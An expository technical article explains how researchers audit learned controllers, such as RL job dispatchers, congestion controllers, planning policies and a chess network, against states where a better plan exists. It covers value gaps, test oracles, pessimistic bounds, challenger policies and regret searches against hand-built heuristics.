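# Auditing learned control policies against labelled cases of suboptimal behaviour

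## Learned controllers and what counts as a badly handled state

A learned controller is a rule for choosing actions that a computer has worked out from data or by trial and error, rather than one an engineer wrote by hand. Such controllers choose the picture quality of streamed video, set the sending rate of network connections, divide work among servers, and drive cars or balance robots in simulation. To audit a controller against labelled cases, researchers collect situations and label each one by whether the controller could clearly have done better there. The labelled cases help them judge how far to rely on the controller.

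Most of the difficulty is in determining what counts as "better". Engineers tend to use learning for tasks where nobody knows the best action, so they can't simply look up whether the controller took it.

### A dispatcher that learned by trial and error

One controller of this kind assigns computing jobs to servers. The task comes from Park, an open platform that, according to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), lets machine-learning researchers work on problems from computer systems without handling the systems' details. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Discrete World Models for Adaptive Load Balancing* (Redovian, 2025) describes the simulation as having ten servers, the fastest of which works seven times as quickly as the slowest. Jobs arrive at random moments. Most are small, a few are very large, and in the default setting they keep the system at 90% load. Whenever a job arrives,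 the controller sees its size and the queue at each server, and picks a server. The controller learns how to pick through reinforcement learning (RL), rather than following a rule supplied by an engineer. A training program lets it try assignments, gives it a penalty that grows with the time jobs spend unfinished, and adjusts it to reduce the penalty.

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, examined a controller that had learned this task and found that it repeatedly sent small jobs to slow servers while fast servers sat idle. Anyone watching the queues would call that a mistake. Explaining why it is one, in a way that also applies to cases an observer could not judge, requires some terminology.

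The *state*, written s, is the description of the system from which the controller chooses: here, the size of the new job and the ten queues. An *action*, a, is the choice of a server. The *policy*, π, is the controller itself, regarded as a mapping from states to actions, so that π(s) is the server it picks in state s. After each action the controller receives a reward (a penalty is a negative reward), and the *return* is the total reward over a run. Researchers often discount later rewards, which makes the return

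r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with γ a number between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 gives distant consequences almost full weight.

The *value* of a state, V^π(s), is the expected return of a run that starts in s and follows π. V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s. Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards, so V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) among the available actions.

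A return can't be judged on its own, because the same penalty may be very good under a heavy workload and very poor under a light one. Auditors therefore often compare the audited policy's result with that of a *reference policy*, which can be another controller, a planning program or a person, in the same situation. The *regret* is the reference policy's return minus the audited policy's return over a whole scenario. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) similarly argues that reported gains from learned systems that manage software services do not establish progress until someone compares those systems with the controllers already in use, under the disturbances of real operation.

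### Why a good average is weak evidence

Suppose a dispatcher handles 10,000 jobs that take five minutes each on average, and it blunders on ten of them, adding three minutes each time. The blunders account for 30 of the 50,000 minutes, or 0.06%. Ordinary day-to-day variation in traffic would hide a difference that small.

The controller that Hè and colleagues examined shows the pattern on a larger scale. On ordinary workloads, its completion times were on average 0.29% worse than those of the best of three simple hand-written rules. On workloads that the researchers' search program constructed to expose poor performance, they were 43.49% worse on average and 203.80% worse at most. Those workloads are feasible, but the search selected them because the controller handled them badly, so the figures don't show how often an operator would encounter one. They do show that the controller could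 handle particular workloads very poorly despite its small average shortfall on ordinary ones.

Rare catastrophic failures take many random tests to find. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε test runs. If a car company decides that a single at-fault accident outweighs 100 million faultless miles, it would have to drive at least that far to get meaningful evidence that its cars are safe enough. They also trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet, and after 300,000 training runs it still fell about once in every 110,000 runs. At that rate, a tester who makes 110,000 random runs has roughly a 37% chance of seeing no fall. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about 330,000 runs, which is more than the training took.

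A fall is easy to see, but a job that took four minutes when one would have been enough looks like any other four-minute job, however many extra tests are run. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives an extreme example from Cart Pole, a standard exercise in keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Every successful run earns the same reward, so a tester cannot use reward to identify the successes that came close to failing.

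### The missing specification

In ordinary software testing, someone writes down the correct output and compares the program's output with it. A *test oracle* is any procedure for deciding whether observed behaviour is wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Without an automated oracle, a human has to judge each case.

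For some properties of a controller, the oracle is easy to write. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a function that takes the record of a run and returns pass or fail, for instance by detecting a crash or a broken safety rule. Decision quality is harder to check because, as He, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from the Test*, the best achievable return is usually unknown or impossible to compute in the complex environments where people use reinforcement learning, and expert reviewers cannot keep up with the number of situations. One of their examples is a robot arm that completes its task but wastes energy, which triggers no alarm. The dispatcher is just as hard to check, since its task is a classic queueing problem for which, Redovian notes, nobody knows a closed-form optimal solution.

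The reward function ranks outcomes but sets no threshold below which an outcome counts as wrong, so it is not a complete specification. A threshold at some fixed return would be in the wrong place whenever conditions were unusually hard or easy.

Auditors have to work with imperfect oracles instead. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles in general as heuristics, which help a tester decide but sometimes lead to the wrong decision. When an oracle is used to label a learned controller's states, false alarms put wrong labels into the collection, while any bad states it misses leave the collection incomplete without making the existing labels wrong.

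### A bad state as a gap in value

Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, got round the missing specification by comparing what a policy achieves with what was achievable. They work in AI planning, the study of programs that find sequences of actions leading to a goal. In their definition, a state s is a bug in policy π if

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0.

This means that some other policy would do better starting from s. The absolute value lets the formula work both for objectives where higher is better and for costs, where lower is better. The paper calls the quantity the testing-objective gap, but *value gap* is shorter, and *suboptimal state* is a plainer name for the bug.

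This definition requires only that the policy take a state as its input and that the tester be able to express the objective as a value. Nobody has to list forbidden outcomes or look inside the neural network. The difficulty is computing V*(s), which means solving the problem the controller was trained to solve. Steinmetz and colleagues note that deciding whether a state is a bug is at least as hard as optimal planning. In a small enough model, a program can compute V* and rank every action exactly, as *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) does to obtain its oracle. In other models, testers use oracles that confirm some bugs by finding a better plan.

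The formula also leaves open the choice of V, the testing objective, which need not be the objective that the policy learned from. If the two are the same, the audit checks whether the controller does what it was trained to do. He et al. take this approach, and add that a tester with a further concern can write it into the reward and run the test again. Steinmetz et al. argue that a different, simpler objective often makes more sense. For example, a driving policy learns to avoid crashes and to arrive quickly, among other things. Avoiding crashes is essential, but it is unrealistic to expect a learned policy to be optimal on travel time, so an audit against travel time may keep finding bugs that nobody considers important.

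Their own experiments tested neural policies on standard planning tasks under two objectives. One gave a policy 1 if it reached the goal from the test state and 0 if it did not. The other measured the cost of the plan. In Gripper, a task about a robot carrying balls between rooms, the policy reached the goal from every test state, so it had no bugs under the first objective. Under the second, the researchers' oracles confirmed about 90% of the same kind of states as bugs. Both results are correct, so saying that a policy "has few bad states" means little without a stated objective.

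Testing only against the training objective can miss faults in the reward itself. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) imagine a spaceship whose reward puts too much weight on landing fast. Its policy may hit the ground at high speed and still collect close to the maximum return. An audit using the same reward would find a small value gap and pass the policy. Detecting the fault requires an objective from outside the training process, such as whether the ship lands intact.

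### Failure and avoidable failure

Earlier work on testing controllers mostly searched for disturbances that lead to a failure, such as a crash, a fall or a missed goal. Steinmetz and colleagues argue that a tester also needs to know whether the failure was avoidable. If a run has value 1 when it avoids the failure and 0 when it does not, the earlier methods look for states with V^π(s) = 0. A bug is an *avoidable failure*, which also requires that some other policy π′ has V^π′(s) = 1 from the same state. If a car is already sliding towards a wall and no steering or braking could save it, the state is a failure, but the policy is not to blame for what happens next. An earlier state, from which braking would still have worked, may well be a bug.

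The omission matters most when the search is automated. A program that looks for the lowest return will tend towards situations where no policy can do well, because returns are lowest there. Hè and colleagues report that such searches in networking often turn up outages in which no policy can succeed. They contrast these with the case of Sage, a learned controller that sets the sending rate of network connections. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage backed off sharply after each loss and gave up 94% of the achievable throughput. BBR, an existing hand-designed controller, ran close to full capacity on the same link, which is enough to show that Sage's failure was avoidable.

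In a random environment, "the same conditions" needs a careful definition. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* defines a test case as a state together with a key that fixes all the simulator's random draws. Two policies that start from the same test case face the same draws, and anyone can replay the comparison later. But under a single key, an action may be best only because of something nobody could have foreseen, such as a huge job arriving a second later. V*(s) is an expectation over all such events, so a label based on one key is weaker than one based on many.

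A controller may also perform badly because it lacks information. The dispatcher in Park relies on its own estimate of the work it has sent to each server, and Hè and colleagues note that it does not directly observe how busy a server is at that moment. A policy with full information may outperform every policy limited to the dispatcher's inputs, in which case retraining on those inputs will not close the gap. To attribute the gap to the controller rather than its sensors, an auditor has to give the reference policy the same inputs.

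### Three states worked by hand

A dispatcher with two servers is a small enough example to compute all these quantities. The fast server needs 1 minute for a job and the slow one needs 4. Each server clears its backlog before it starts a new job. One job arrives, the policy picks a server, and the run ends when that job is done. The return is minus the number of minutes from the job's arrival to its completion.

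| State | Backlog, fast server | Backlog, slow server | Job done if sent to fast | Job done if sent to slow | Policy picks | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 min | 0 min | 1 min | 4 min | slow | 3 min |
| B | 10 min | 20 min | 11 min | 24 min | fast | 0 min |
| C | 2.8 min | 0 min | 3.8 min | 4 min | slow | 0.2 min |

The *action gap* is the value lost by taking one particular action and acting optimally afterwards:

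V*(s) − Q*(s,a).

The action gap is zero for a best action and positive for any other. In state A, V*(A) is −1 and Q*(A, slow) is −4, so sending the job to the slow server has an action gap of 3 minutes. The value gap is also 3 minutes here, because the run contains a single decision. In longer runs the two can differ, because a state can have a value gap even when the policy takes a best action there, if it chooses a suboptimal one later.

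State B has by far the worst result in the table, but the policy chose correctly. The job takes 11 minutes because both servers were already overloaded, and the alternative would have taken 24. Suppose an engineer had filled in the missing specification with a sensible-looking rule such as "no job may take longer than ten minutes". This rule would flag the correct choice in B and miss the bad one in A, where the job took four times as long as necessary. No time limit can flag A's 4 minutes without also flagging B's 11.

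State C is harder to classify. The policy picked the idle slow server, and the job took 4 minutes when 3.8 was possible. Because the gap is above zero, C is a bug under the strict definition, just like A. Few operators would agree, and they would have better reasons than the gap being only 12 seconds.

One of those grounds is measurement. The right choice in C changes when the fast server's backlog reaches 3 minutes. If the auditor's figure of 2.8 is an estimate and the true backlog is 3.1, the label is wrong because the policy chose correctly. In A, the label would change only if the fast server had more than 3 minutes of unnoticed work.

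Whether C counts as a bad state also depends on where the run stops. Suppose a second job arrives immediately behind the first, and the objective is the sum of the two completion times. In C, the policy's choice gives 4 minutes for the first job and, with the second sent to the fast server, 3.8 minutes for the second. The supposedly better choice gives 3.8 and then 4, so both total 7.8 minutes and the gap disappears. A is still a bad state after the same change. Sending the first job to the slow server and the second to the fast one gives a total of 4 + 1 = 5 minutes, which is 2 minutes more than the 1 + 2 = 3 from sending both to the fast server.

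### How large a gap has to be

For reasons like these, auditors speak of *clearly* suboptimal behaviour and label a state only if its value gap exceeds a margin δ that they choose. With a margin of one minute, A gets the label and C does not. The oracle used by He and colleagues flags a starting state when a second agent's return beats that of the tested agent by more than δ. They set δ to zero in all their experiments, so their average of 2,518 optimality issues per environment may include many cases like C alongside cases like A, in unknown proportions. Hè and colleagues are stricter about which states they act on. They mark a state as risky only if the regret over the whole scenario reaches a threshold and the reference policy also does better from that state.

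A margin hides small losses, even when they add up to a large one. A dispatcher that meets state C a thousand times a day loses 200 minutes there, as much as it would lose in 67 visits to state A, but an audit with a one-minute margin would never report state C. That is acceptable in an audit for blunders but a poor choice in an audit for waste. In both cases, the margin needs to be set before the results come in, because an auditor who can raise it afterwards can make almost any controller look sound.

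### The steps of an audit

The first step in an audit is to propose states to test. These may come from logs of real operation, from an expert's list of awkward situations, or from *fuzzing*, which generates test states automatically by making random or guided changes to known ones. For the two-server dispatcher, a fuzzer might take state B and vary the backlogs.

Next, the auditor needs evidence of whether the value gap at each proposed state exceeds the margin before the state can become a *labelled case*. The case has to include whatever another person would need to replay it.

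Once a bad state is confirmed, the auditor knows that something goes wrong from that state on, but not which decision is responsible. The auditor then searches the run for the *fault*, the decision or combination of decisions that caused the problem. State A has only one candidate, but a run of several hundred dispatches has several hundred, and the harmful ones may do harm only in combination.

The auditor can then score the policy, for example by the share of labelled cases it handles badly or by the total value it loses on them. Finally, the auditor infers from that score how the policy will behave in unlabelled states. This inference depends heavily on where the labelled cases came from. If a search program selected them for being difficult, a policy that mishandles 40% of them may mishandle far fewer than 40% of the states that arise in use.

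## Confirming a bad state with an exact solution or a better plan

The label on a test state depends on V*(s), which a program can compute exactly in only a few settings. In other settings, the auditor has to show that the policy's value is below V*(s) without knowing V*(s) itself.

### Exact values from a model checker

A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes a complete description of an environment, with every state, every action and the probability of every outcome, and computes how likely a policy is to reach a goal. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* applies one called Storm to seven small environments, including a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in it, a workshop with random job durations and a dam with random inflow. V*(s) is then the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from s, and an action's value is the probability-weighted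 average of the values of the states it may lead to:

Q*(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · V*(s′)

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Suppose that on a slippery grid the action "right" moves the agent to the intended tile with probability 0.8 and to each of two neighbouring tiles with probability 0.1. If those three tiles have values 0.9, 0.5 and 0 (a hole), Q*(s, right) is 0.72 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.77. If "right" is the best action and the policy picks another with Q* = 0.60, the action gap is 0.17.

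The results rank the actions in every state and identify the dead ends, where V*(s) = 0. An auditor can also fix the policy's choices and compute V^π(s) in the same way, which gives the exact value gap. Both values average over the random outcomes, so luck can't affect the label. But someone has to write a complete description of the environment, and it has to be small enough for a program to work through entirely.

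The study used its exact results to grade language models that explain controllers' decisions, by asking them, for instance, which action was best in a given state. The strongest of three models passed 85% of the test cases, compared with 51% for random answers. The same rankings would work for grading a controller, provided the auditor checks more than individual actions. Steinmetz and colleagues illustrate why with two states, each one step from the goal and one step from the other. If only reaching the goal matters, moving to the other state is among the best actions in both, because the goal is still reachable from there. A policy that always makes this move goes back and forth forever, never reaching the goal, so its value gap is as large as possible even though it has no action gap in any state.

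### Grading a chess program against perfect play

Chess endgames provide exact labels on a much larger scale. An endgame tablebase lists, for every position with only a few pieces left, the result of perfect play and the moves that achieve it. Tablebases now cover up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used them to grade Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations before the program chooses a move.

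The researchers listed every legal position in nine endgames with three or four pieces, counting symmetrical positions once. They kept the roughly 20.7 million won and drawn positions in which the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win. They tested a weak network, trained for only 60 updates from random play, and a strong one from the same series, each with and without search.

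In the nine endgames combined, the weak network made mistakes in 10.0% of positions without search and in 0.83% with a search of 400 simulations per move. The strong network made mistakes in 0.23% of positions without search and in 0.0035% with search. That 0.0035% amounts to 714 mistakes. None of them were in three-piece endgames, and 423 were in positions with a king and one pawn on each side.

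Search corrected all the network's errors at shallow depths. The remaining mistakes were in deep positions, meaning wins that take many moves to complete or draws where the punishment for a wrong move arrives much later. Without search, the strong network did worst at depths with few positions, possibly because it had rarely met such positions in training, though Haque and colleagues did not count how often it had. The network also erred more often on unusual results. Only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions were draws, and it got about 2% of those wrong, compared with 0.25% for that endgame as a whole. Haque's thesis, *On the Road to Perfection*, extends the study to five pieces.

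All these rates weight every position equally, however rarely it occurs in real games. The definition of a mistake has the same loophole as the two-state example, since a program could preserve its win on every move without getting closer to checkmate. Haque and colleagues leave open how often the fifty-move rule would then apply, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

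In one of their case studies, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network alone slightly preferred the pawn move. Searches of up to 1,600 simulations switched to the king move because the network overrated the resulting position, and the program settled on the pawn move only at about 2,700 simulations. An auditor without a tablebase who trusted the 1,600-simulation search over the network alone would have labelled a correct decision as a mistake. To confirm a bad state, an auditor therefore needs a result that some policy can actually achieve, not just a stronger program's opinion.

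### Why confirmation takes a better plan

Steinmetz and colleagues state this requirement as a proposition. The version here is for costs, where lower is better; for rewards, the inequalities are reversed.

Let H(s) be a *pessimistic bound*, meaning a cost that is certainly no lower than the optimum: V*(s) ≤ H(s). The cost of any plan that works from s is such a bound, because the best plan can't cost more than that one. Now suppose that H(s) < V^π(s). Then

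V*(s) ≤ H(s) < V^π(s),

so H(s) lies between the two values whose distance matters, and

V^π(s) − V*(s) ≥ V^π(s) − H(s) > 0.

The state is a bug, and the value gap is at least V^π(s) − H(s) (Proposition 8 in their paper). In state A of the two-server example, the 1-minute alternative is enough to prove a gap of at least 3 minutes, even without a proof that 1 minute is optimal.

The proof depends on the guarantee that V*(s) ≤ H(s). An *optimistic bound* h(s) has the opposite guarantee, h(s) ≤ V*(s), and planning researchers have developed many ways to compute such bounds quickly. For the dispatcher, one optimistic bound would be 1 minute, the time the fast server needs for a job when it has no backlog. In state B the policy took 11 minutes, 10 more than this bound, but the backlogs made 11 minutes the best possible result. A policy whose cost exceeds an optimistic bound may therefore still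 be optimal.

An auditor comparing two states may not need optimistic bounds to confirm a bug. Suppose the policy's cost is 10 in state s₀ and 18 in a nearby state s, while the optimal cost lies between 8 and 10 in s₀ and between 9 and 12 in s. From s₀ to s, the optimal cost rises by at most 4 while the policy's cost rises by 8, so the policy gets worse relative to the optimum and s is a bug. But the upper bound of 12 in s is already below the policy's cost of 18, so Proposition 8 confirms s without any reference to s₀.

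Theorem 12 of the paper establishes that this always happens. To see why, suppose Proposition 8 does not apply, so that V^π(s) ≤ H(s). The policy's cost in s₀ is at least h(s₀), since no policy can beat an optimistic bound. The rise in the policy's cost therefore satisfies

V^π(s) − V^π(s₀) ≤ H(s) − h(s₀).

The limit on how far the optimal cost could have moved is the larger of the right-hand side and the difference between h(s) and H(s₀). So the policy's cost can't have risen by more than this limit, and the comparison confirms nothing.

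A second comparison is meant to find states where the optimal cost falls by more than the policy's cost. If H(s) < h(s₀), the optimal cost falls by at least h(s₀) − H(s) from s₀ to s. If V^π(s) ≤ H(s) as well, the policy's cost also falls by at least that much, so again there is nothing to report. The paper shows that no other way of combining such bounds works.

Optimistic bounds can still help the auditor label a state as handled well, because no policy can do better from s if h(s) equals V^π(s). The theorem also does not rule out using knowledge about how states are related. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) used such knowledge to find bugs much faster than search does.

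### Four ways to find the better plan

Steinmetz and colleagues built four oracles for their experiments with neural planning policies. A fuzzer supplied up to 200 test states for each task. For each state, an oracle had to show that the goal was reachable if the policy never reached it, or that a better plan existed if the policy did reach it.

In *plan improvement*, the auditor gives the policy's own plan to Aras, an existing program that searches for better versions of a given plan. If Aras finds one, the state is a bug.

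*Lookahead* tries every sequence of up to two actions from the test state, then runs the policy from the state each sequence reaches. The test state is a bug if any of these runs reaches the goal at a lower total cost than the policy did alone, or reaches it when the policy alone failed. The researchers stopped at two actions because their policies were slow, typically needing at least 0.2 seconds per decision and often hundreds of decisions per run. With ten actions available in each state, there are 100 two-action sequences, and running the policy for 100 decisions after each one takes more than half an hour per test state.

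The *undo* oracle applies only where the effects of every action can be repaired. A plan then exists from every test state, so any failure to reach the goal is a bug, and confirming it requires no search.

*Return to the start* relies on the fuzzer having reached the test state s by walking from another state s₀. If every action has an inverse, one plan from s is to walk back to s₀ and follow the policy from there. Suppose walking back costs 3 and the policy's plan from s₀ costs 20. If the policy's plan from s costs more than 23, s is a bug.

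The table gives the average percentage of states that the oracles confirmed as bugs. "Perfect" is an oracle that correctly decides whether the goal was reachable. In domains where all actions can be undone, the undo oracle is perfect. For the other domains, the researchers wrote a special perfect oracle.

| Domain | Goal not reached: lookahead | Goal not reached: perfect | Goal reached: lookahead | Goal reached: Aras | Goal reached: return to start |
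|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 97.8 | 100 | 37.1 | 48.6 | 1.5 |
| Satellite | 88.2 | 100 | 70.5 | 37.4 | 1.0 |
| Blocksworld | 65.3 | 100 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 5.0 |
| Scanalyzer | 40.7 | 100 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| VisitAll | 19.8 | 100 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| Floortile | 0.7 | 4.6 | 33.7 | 49.0 | n/a |
| Matching Blocksworld | 0.5 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 60.0 | n/a |

Lookahead confirmed nearly every avoidable failure in Transport but missed four out of five in VisitAll. It chooses only the first two actions and leaves the rest to the audited policy, so it can't expose a failure if the policy also fails from every state within two steps. It therefore works best on isolated mistakes, and a policy that fails across a whole region of states will look better than it is.

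The perfect oracle's figures for Floortile and Matching Blocksworld are low for a different reason. Both domains contain dead ends, and no plan existed for about 95% of the test states where the policy failed in Floortile and 99% in Matching Blocksworld. Almost none of these failures were therefore the policy's fault.

Steinmetz and colleagues call all these percentages recall. But for states where the policy reached the goal, they are only the share of test states confirmed as bugs. The total number of bugs is unknown because optimal planning was infeasible in most domains. The 49% for lookahead in Blocksworld is a lower bound on how often the policy's plan there was suboptimal. Aras and lookahead find different bugs, so it makes sense to run both. Return to the start takes little compute but rarely finds anything, because going all the way back is seldom an improvement.

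### Policies saved during training

Earlier versions of the deployed policy, produced during training, are another source of better plans. An earlier version may be worse overall and still handle a particular state better. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, keep these versions and run them against the final policy. If any of them does better from state s, then s is a bug.

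Sievers and colleagues also combine policies within a single run. Suppose the final policy takes 12 steps from state s to an intermediate state t, then 10 more to the goal. An earlier version gets from s to t in 5 steps but never reaches the goal. Following the earlier version to t and the final policy from there takes 15 steps instead of 22, which confirms the bug under Proposition 8. Their method can alternate between policies in any order. In experiments with the same type of neural policy that Steinmetz and colleagues used, the method was competitive with the best existing oracles, and adding it to them gave the best results.

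### Challengers trained on test data

He et al. flag a state when a second agent, the *challenger*, earns a higher return from it than the audited agent does. They train the challenger themselves. They first test the audited agent for two hours, looking for crashes and similar failures, and record everything it does. They then train the challenger on this recording by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of past runs without further access to the environment.

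The study compared three training methods in five simulated tasks. One only imitates the recorded actions. The table shows the other two, CQL and BCQ. CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the recording, and BCQ restricts the challenger to actions similar to the recorded ones.

| Task | Audited agent's mean return | CQL challenger's mean return | BCQ challenger's mean return | States flagged with CQL | States flagged with BCQ |
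|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 499.8 | 496.0 | 84 | 106 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −126.6 | −128.2 | 2,144 | 3,752 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −83.3 | −84.2 | 4,811 | 5,450 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,174 | 3,204 | 875 | 1,739 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 3,997 | 4,004 | 779 | 1,543 |

In the first three tasks, the CQL challengers earned more on average, but the BCQ challengers exposed more bad states. The evidence is strongest in MountainCar. In CartPole and Acrobot, the margins of error on the number of flagged states overlap, and the differences in return are small in all three tasks. The two measures can disagree because average return depends on how much a challenger wins or loses by, while the number of flagged states depends only on how often it wins. A challenger that is slightly better than the agent from many states and much worse from a few can have a poor average and still expose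 many bad states. In Acrobot, both challengers exposed bad states despite having lower average returns than the agent.

He and colleagues also retrained the audited agents on the runs where the challengers had done better. Average returns rose in all five tasks, including by 12% in Walker2D. A new search for safety failures in Acrobot found 265, compared with 1,184 for the original agent. More training on good runs of any kind might also have helped, but the improvement suggests that the agents had something useful to learn from the flagged states.

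It is harder to accept He and colleagues' view that a challenger finding nothing confirms that the audited agent is near-optimal. Proposition 8 doesn't support this, because failing to find a better plan doesn't show that none exists, as lookahead's results in VisitAll show. A challenger's failure is also particularly weak evidence, because the challenger has learned from the audited agent's own behaviour and BCQ keeps it close to that behaviour, so it is likely to share many of the agent's faults. They say elsewhere in the paper that a challenger may miss problems in states that the safety tests barely explored, and that the number of flagged states is a lower bound.

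### Separating bad policies from impossible tasks

When an agent fails outright, a search planner can help determine whether the task was possible. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, built a tool called AIProbe to do this. It generates thousands of varied tasks and gives each one to both the agent and a planner. The planner can take the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's model or reward function. It tries sequences of actions in the simulator until it finds any safe way to complete the task. AIProbe records an agent error if the planner succeeds where the agent failed, and an environment error if the planner finds no safe plan.

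An agent can fail far more tasks than it has errors. In Lava, a grid task where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava, the agent failed an average of 6,815 out of 10,000 tasks. None of these had a safe solution, so AIProbe recorded no agent errors. When the researchers removed the information about lava from the agent's model, it also failed about 2,140 tasks that the planner could solve.

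A verdict of agent error is more reliable than a verdict that the task is impossible, because it comes with a plan that anyone can replay, as Proposition 8 requires. Showing that a task is impossible requires ruling out every plan, and AIProbe's main search only samples some of them. Mehta and colleagues compared it with breadth-first search, which tries all sequences of actions in order of length, allowing 30 minutes per task. In Lava, both searches found the same number of impossible tasks. In the video game Flappy Bird, AIProbe's search labelled 817 of 10,000 tasks impossible and ran out of time on 7,711. Breadth-first search showed only 20 to be impossible and ran out of time on 8,569. It may have been too slow to confirm the others, but until they are confirmed, "no plan found" is a more accurate label for them than "impossible".

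The planner can also rewind the simulator after a bad outcome, so some of its plans may depend on information that the agent never had. Mehta and colleagues deliberately count missing information as an agent error, which is reasonable for deciding whether to deploy a system but not for judging the policy alone.

### False alarms when outcomes are random

Apart from the exact methods, the oracles described so far compare results from individual runs. That is enough in a deterministic environment, where a plan that worked once will work again, but not when outcomes are random.

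Comparing single runs can cause false alarms in plan improvement, lookahead, return to the start, saved policies, challengers and search planners, but not in exact model checking. Even the undo oracle can give false alarms, because one failure to reach the goal may be bad luck and is weak evidence of the policy's chances.

The problem gets worse as the oracle tries more alternatives. Suppose a lookahead with five actions per state tries all 25 two-step detours, and none is actually better or worse than the policy's own choice. If the result of each run depends only on luck, independently of the others, the policy's run has a 1 in 26 chance of being the best. The other 96% of the time, at least one detour will beat it and the oracle will report a bug that isn't there.

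Mehta and colleagues did not address this problem. One of their tasks, a walking robot, has slight randomness in its physics simulation, which their planner can't handle. They report how often the robot failed there (about 7,900 times in 10,000 tasks) but not how many of those failures were due to its policy.

As a remedy, He and colleagues run both agents five times from each state and flag the state only if a statistical test finds the challenger's returns significantly higher at the 5% level. On a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, this flagged 88 states on average. The test would still wrongly flag up to 50 of every 1,000 states where the two agents are equally good, and He and colleagues do not say how many states they tested to find the 88.

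Five runs are also too few to reveal rare disasters. A challenger might earn slightly more than the audited agent in 19 runs out of 20 but fall over in the other. Its expected return may be much lower, but there is a 77% chance that five runs will include no fall, in which case the test may well flag the state. An auditor can reduce both risks by treating a flagged state as a candidate and comparing the same two policies again on a larger set of new runs. The old runs are likely to overstate the alternative's return because they were used to select the state.

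## Using hand-built controllers as the yardstick

Engineers wrote network controllers by hand for decades before anyone trained one. An auditor can therefore often find a better plan than the learned controller's by running an existing controller in the same situation, without a search. Hè and colleagues built their auditing framework, REGUARD, on this idea and applied it to three learned controllers. Pensieve picks the bitrate, and so the picture quality, of each short chunk of a streamed video. Sage handles congestion control, which means setting a connection's sending rate, and Park dispatches jobs.

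### Searching for the scenario with the largest regret

A *scenario*, e, is a sequence of conditions that the controller does not choose, such as a link's bandwidth, delay and packet loss in each interval, or the times and sizes of arriving jobs. If J(π;e) is the expected return of policy π in scenario e, and π* is the best policy for that scenario, the regret is

R(e) = J(π*;e) − J(π;e).

The optimal policy π* is unknown, so REGUARD runs several hand-built rules, or *heuristics*, and uses the one that gets the highest reward in that scenario in place of π*. For Sage, the heuristics are the congestion controllers BBR, Cubic and NewReno. For Park, one heuristic picks the server that would finish the job soonest, another picks the server with the shortest queue, and a third picks the fastest server. The measured regret, R̂(e), is the learned policy's regret against the best heuristic.

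A single hand-built controller would be a poor yardstick. In *AdvNet*, Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) compared every pair of 17 congestion controllers from the Linux kernel, searching for network conditions in which one did worse than the other. They found such conditions in 448 of 544 cases. Different versions of BBR would also give different yardsticks, because in some of these scenarios version 1 achieved more than five times the throughput of version 3.

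To find bad scenarios, REGUARD trains a second program that sets the next bandwidth or the next job at each step. This program's reward is the measured regret, so it gets no reward for an outage that ruins every controller's result equally. Operators can limit what the program may do, for instance by capping packet loss.

REGUARD tests Sage and its rivals under the same conditions by running each controller in its own copy of an emulated network and changing all the links at the same moment. The copies have separate queues, so one controller's packets can't delay another's, and REGUARD discards any step in which the copies fall out of sync. For Park, it copies the simulator's complete state and runs each heuristic from that copy on the same jobs.

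### Why the measured regret is a lower bound

The argument behind Proposition 8 carries over to whole scenarios. The best possible policy does at least as well as the best heuristic, so

R̂(e) ≤ R(e).

Theorem 1 in Hè and colleagues' paper concerns how close the search comes to the worst scenario that exists. Let ẽ be the scenario that the search returns and e* the one with the largest true regret. The *search error*, ε, limits how far R̂(ẽ) can fall below the largest measured regret in any permitted scenario. The *reference error*, δ(e*), limits how far the best heuristic can fall below the best policy in e*. Then

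R(ẽ) ≥ R̂(ẽ) ≥ R̂(e*) − ε ≥ R(e*) − δ(e*) − ε.

The first step is the lower bound above, the second follows from the definition of ε, and the third from the definition of δ. With a measured regret of 40, a search error of 5 and a reference error of 15, the worst true regret would lie between 40 and 60.

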